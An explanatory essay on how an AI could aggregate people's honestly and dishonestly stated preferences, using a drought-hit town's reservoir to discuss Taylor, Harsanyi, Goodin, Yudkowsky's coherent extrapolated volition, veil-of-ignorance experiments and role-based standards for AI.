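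Jessica Taylor, a former AI alignment researcher, argues that some basic preferences are bound to be selfish. Alice's nerves connect her brain to her own stomach and not to Bob's, so it would be odd if her brain cared equally about both. Evolution also favoured people who looked after themselves. When people report purely unselfish preferences, Taylor thinks they have usually left out the selfish ones or presented them as altruism. An institution that demands altruism can't easily check whether anyone feels it, so it will mostly get false reports. In the extreme case, if everyone says they want only the common good and an AI tries to work out the common good by averaging those answers, it learns nothing about the concrete things people want, such as water.

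Taylor's evidence that such false reports are common is mostly everyday observations, such as people who claim not to mind which restaurant they go to. The argument about nerves is stronger, but it only makes some selfishness likely. It gives no reason to think that a household's selfish wants outweigh its concern for the neighbours.

Taylor suggests that people should pursue their own interests within rules they would want everyone to follow, not that an AI should help them take whatever they want. A chess player wants to win but also wants both sides to keep to the rules. Similarly, the household can want the £1,000 and also want a rule against taking it, because if all 1,000 households take the water, each ends up £500 worse off. So the household may be expressing a preference about rules when it answers the AI and a preference about water when it uses the tap.

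The AI could respect both by charging £1,500 for every £1,000 worth of extra water, which covers the damage. The household wouldn't buy any, and it wouldn't have to pretend it had never wanted the water. But this works only where the AI can measure what people take. The household took extra water when the meter broke, even though it wanted a rule.

### Wants that can't all be met

Some readers of Taylor's essay replied that rules can't settle every conflict, because people also want to be ahead of each other. One asked whether it would make sense to build an AI aligned with both players in a chess game. Taylor answered that such people want the contest to exist as well as to win it. The reader pointed out that the contest's existence satisfies only their wish to play.

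Suppose 300 households each want the greenest lawn in town, but only one can have it. If the AI gave all 300 more water, it would drain the reservoir and barely change the ranking. The reader could think of only one way for everybody to win, and found it deeply wrong: letting people compete against simulated rivals they believed were real. Taylor accepted that without simulated rivals many real people have to lose, but thought people enjoy a contest partly because they might lose.

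The AI could still count the wish for status when it adds up people's honest preferences. If first place is worth the same to every household, the total is the same whoever wins, so the wish gives the AI no reason to favour one lawn over another. But the water households use while competing does affect the total, so the AI might advise all 300 to water less.

### Leaving some preferences out

In a 1977 essay, Harsanyi argued that utilitarians should give no weight to antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He reasoned that utilitarians care about people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help that person hurt someone else.

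Harsanyi's rule wouldn't exclude the household's wish for the water, because the household wants £1,000 and would be just as happy if the reservoir refilled itself overnight. A malicious household would want the neighbours' supply to run dry even if it gained nothing. The rule is relevant to the lawns, since a household can come first by improving its own lawn or by spoiling everyone else's, and wanting to spoil the others looks a lot like envy.

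Taylor doubts that individuals often have reason for spite. Among 100 competitors, someone who uses 1 unit of energy to destroy 10 units of one rival's energy lowers the rivals' average by only about 0.1 units. Spite makes more sense between two hostile groups, where one side's loss benefits the other. In the discussion that followed, Taylor became less sure that spite between individuals was rare.

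In a 1986 essay, the political philosopher Robert Goodin called this kind of screening "laundering" preferences. He argued that it needn't conflict with respect for people's own choices, because people often launder their preferences themselves. When they know they are deciding for everybody, they may set aside wishes they would be ashamed to defend in public. The household that spoke up for sharing wrongly predicted that it would never take the water. But on this view, it may have been choosing which of its preferences should count in a public decision rather than lying about its values.

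One objection is that somebody has to decide which preferences to remove. The AI can respect households' decisions to remove their own. But if the AI or its designers decide, they impose their own view of which wishes are decent, and a list that seems sensible to them may seem cruel to a later generation.

Screening out certain motives also gives people a new reason to conceal them. If the AI ignores envy, a household that resents its neighbour's sprinkler will say it wants a sprinkler ban to save water. The AI would have to detect the envy before it could ignore it.

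### What would a better version of the household want?

Yudkowsky (2004) was equally wary of lists. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he expected that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights for an AI to protect, he "would get at least three Wrong". He proposed that a very powerful AI should instead work out what people would want if they knew more, had more time to think, were more like the people they wish they were, and had matured together. The AI would act where these wishes agreed.

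In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. In a harder example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and if his hatred faded, he would be horrified at what he had planned. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred does not want to kill Steve, in the sense of "want" that matters.

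*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal on the reference site Arbital, describes a man who campaigns against green shoes and believes he does so out of kindness. If he could see a printout of his emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind. So the proposal is also meant to deal with people who have deceived themselves.

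More knowledge might not change what the household with the broken meter wants, because it may already know that its neighbours bear almost all of the damage. However long it thinks, it is still better off taking the water. If a better version of the household would leave the water alone, that is probably because the household wishes it were more considerate, or because it would come to care more about its neighbours as they matured together.

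Yudkowsky's AI wouldn't need honest answers to find this out, because it would work from a readout of Fred's brain or a detailed model of his mind. Nobody has such a readout of the households, so the town's AI would have to ask each one what sort of household it wishes it were. "More generous" is just as respectable an answer as "no, we'd leave the water", and it is harder to check. The AI can compare a prediction about water with what happens at a tap, but a household that takes the water may still sincerely wish it hadn't.

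For such a household, the false no is useful because it reports an ideal accurately, even though it predicted behavior badly. Another household may have no such ideal and have said no only to avoid getting a meter. So people need to be honest about who they would like to be, rather than about what they would do. Even a brain readout wouldn't entirely remove the difficulty, since somebody would still have to specify which patterns in the brain are ideals and which are fears.

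Yudkowsky recommends much more caution when people try to do this for each other. A helpful friend shouldn't go beyond what Fred would readily agree to, and if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his answer. The same limit seems right for the town's AI, which has no special insight into anyone's mind. If the AI tells a household that deep down they want to share, and they say they don't, it shouldn't overrule them.

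People might also turn out to be less kind than Yudkowsky hopes. He considers a case where only 20% would care about fairness even after all the improvements. The other 80% might then approve a rule that lets anyone create conscious beings on a computer and torture them, or exclude the 20% from future decisions. He calls this "a real possibility". He would allow an off switch but wouldn't let programmers adjust the process until they liked the result.

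In a note added to Arbital in 2023, he accepts a criticism by Thomas Cederborg that shows how much damage a few spiteful people could do. Suppose people bargain over what the AI should do, and if they can't agree, the AI obeys one person chosen at random. Most people would use that power to make everyone's life better by 1 point. But 1% want everyone else to suffer, and would make their lives worse by 100 points. Without an agreement, the others can expect

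0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

which is worse than nothing. They would do better to hand over all the resources in return for a promise of no harm. The spiteful 1% would get everything without having to hide anything, so honesty alone doesn't make it safe to count every preference.

### Choosing before knowing who gains

Yudkowsky imagines taking advice on what an AI should do, but deleting the adviser's own name from it. This would stop advisers from asking to be given the world, but a keen gardener could still recommend that households with large gardens get more water.

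The philosopher John Rawls proposed a stricter test in the 1970s, which he called the veil of ignorance. People should choose principles for their society as if they didn't know what position they would have in it, so that they couldn't favour themselves. Rawls expected them to protect whoever was worst off, while Harsanyi expected them to choose the highest total welfare, since they were equally likely to turn out to be anyone.

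Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tried this in an online game with 2,508 people in the UK. Each player harvested trees in one of four fields, some much denser than others, and expected a bonus for every tree. Players chose whether an AI assistant should collect as many trees as possible by working in the dense fields or help the players with the sparsest fields. Half of the players knew which field they had when they chose, and the rest found out afterwards. In most versions, computer programs played the other three fields, though players thought people were playing them.

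The table shows how much the veil raised the odds of choosing to help the worst-off. For example, an odds ratio of 2.6 would raise the share of people making that choice from 50% to 72%.

| Study | What was different | People recruited | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original version | 239 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | More people | 890 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | Players moved a figure around a field | 891 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
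| 4 | Players knew the others were programs | 253 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | The choices had only the labels "A" and "B" | 235 | No clear effect |

In study 5, players saw bar charts of the results but no description in words. Those behind the veil still mentioned fairness more often than the others when explaining their choices, but the veil had no clear effect on those choices. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that without a description in words, people may be less likely to reason about morality in a way that affects their decision. People may also infer the respectable answer from a phrase like "most disadvantaged", or the study may have been too small to find the effect.

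After the game, players imagined getting a different field and said which principle they would choose then. Some had chosen to help the worst-off, had benefited from it, and would now lose by it. In study 2, 66% of these players who had chosen behind the veil kept to their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. Weidinger and colleagues take this as a sign that the veil leads people to principles they will stand by. But the two groups may have differed from the start. Players who knew they had a sparse field had a selfish reason to help the worst-off, so their group probably contained more people who had never cared about the principle. The new round was also imaginary, so players gave up nothing by keeping to their choice.

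The same team ran all five studies, and told Nautilus magazine that the work was "only a proof of concept". *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) repeated an older veil experiment with AI agents in place of people. In the original, groups had to agree on how to distribute income before members knew their own. The most popular principle among both people and AI agents was to maximise total income while guaranteeing a minimum for the poorest, a compromise that Weidinger and colleagues didn't offer but suggest testing. The AI groups settled on it more often than the human groups had, and their choices varied with the underlying model and the language in which the agents were described, so the AI results are a poor substitute for a replication with people.

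### Why the veil doesn't uncover self-interest

Suppose the town has four districts, two dry and two well supplied. The AI can pump spare water to either pair, but it loses less water on the way to the well-supplied pair.

| The AI helps | Gain per household in a dry district | Gain per household in a well-supplied district | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dry districts | £40 | £0 | £20 |
| The well-supplied districts | £0 | £60 | £30 |

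A household that knows its district can tell which water plan favours it, and may have a reason to hide that it prefers that plan out of self-interest. If it doesn't know its district, it can't tell which plan that is, so it can't use its answer to get more water for itself, and neither answer would embarrass it in front of the neighbours.

But the AI can't learn from the answer whether the household is selfish. A fair-minded household may choose the dry districts to help those who have least, and a selfish one may choose them because it fears ending up with nothing. A selfish household that likes to gamble may choose the well-supplied districts, and so may an unselfish one that wants the most for the town. The households might agree on a good rule, and the AI still couldn't tell that 400 of them would take water in secret.

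Other experiments suggest that people behind the veil often still act out of self-interest, by seeking insurance against a bad outcome. Bjerk (2016), in *In front of and behind the veil of ignorance*, concluded that most people in a laboratory experiment supported redistribution mainly to protect themselves against bad luck. Schildberg-Hörisch (2010), in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, found that men chose more equal shares mostly as insurance, while women also valued equality for its own sake.

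Weidinger and colleagues disagree. In their first study, whether players mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51% of the variation in what they chose behind the veil, while their attitude to risk accounted for only 6.5%. However, players gave those explanations after choosing, and "I wanted to be fair" sounds better than "I was afraid of getting the worst field". The veil also had an effect in study 4, where players knew they would be helping computer programs, and a wish to insure themselves against getting the worst field would easily explain that.

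Players who knew their field often chose whatever paid them most, and *How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023) reports that they frequently gave the personal benefit as their reason. These players weren't hiding much, and they were anonymous to the rest of their group, with at most £1.50 at stake in the harvest. So the experiments show that the veil changes what people choose, but they don't test whether it makes people more honest.

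A real veil is also hard to arrange outside a laboratory. The households already know who has a garden. The town could settle its drought rules first and then draw lots for the order in which districts lose their supply. Without something like that, the households would only be pretending not to know their position, and a keen gardener might not try very hard to pretend. People behind a veil may also expect to do well. Baumann and Liu (2026), in *Overconfidence behind the veil of ignorance*, plan to test how people's beliefs about their chances of reaching the top affect how they divide income.

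The veil of ignorance also doesn't guarantee agreement. UniDistance, a Swiss university, describes an experiment by Michael Kurschilgen in which some people stated their moral views behind the veil before making choices. They became less selfish but more divided, because some believed in equality and others in efficiency.

### Rules for the AI's job

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI should aim to follow standards that suit its role, rather than people's preferences. Everyone with a stake in the AI should negotiate those standards. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, whatever its passenger wants. An AI that manages a reservoir might have to supply the hospital first, share any shortage equally and never help one household take another's water.

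They point out that people who train chatbots often make judgments of this kind already. Developers ask these trainers whether a response is harmful or helpful, not whether they would personally like it. A person might enjoy a chatbot that copies published stories and still think it shouldn't. Both answers would be honest, and a developer who mistook one for the other would build the wrong system.

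On this approach, the AI doesn't have to decide which preference is the household's real value, and the household can go on wanting the £1,000. The AI asks what the manager of a shared reservoir should do, and that role doesn't include helping with a secret theft. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people can agree on a few rules more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome, and that the approach doesn't depend on anyone being unselfish, because largely self-interested people will accept rules that leave all of them better off.

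People may be more open about their interests in a negotiation, where everybody expects them to have some. A gardener who asks for more water at a public meeting needn't claim to speak for the common good. But negotiators also have reasons to lie. Suppose the gardeners would accept any daily ration of at least 300 litres, and the anglers any ration up to 500. If both say so and split the difference, the ration is 400. If the gardeners claim they need 450, the ration rises to 475. If the anglers also bluff and say they can't accept more than 350, there is no deal, although both sides would have accepted anything from 300 to 500.

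People also tend to favour rules that benefit them. In *When merit breeds luck (or not)*, Bernasconi, Longo and Maggian found that self-interest was the main influence on how people redistributed money when their own was at stake. The households with the most to gain from a lax rule on meters will probably offer other reasons for it, such as privacy. Some of those reasons may be good, and the town can debate them without knowing who is sincere. This is an advantage over asking about motives, because neighbours can examine an argument about meters for themselves but would find it hard to refute a false statement someone makes about themselves.

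If the households can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the AI could follow the rules they would have agreed to. To work out those rules, the AI needs to know what each side could accept, so it must again guess at interests that people may have hidden. It could simulate the negotiation with AI agents, but the agents that Deck and colleagues tested agreed on one principle more readily than people do, so the AI might overlook a real disagreement.

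Some households will break a rule even if every household sincerely supports it. The household that spoke up for sharing would probably have voted to ban secretly taking water, but it took water when its meter broke. The AI can enforce the ban where meters work, but it still has to keep enough water in reserve to cover what households might take where they don't.
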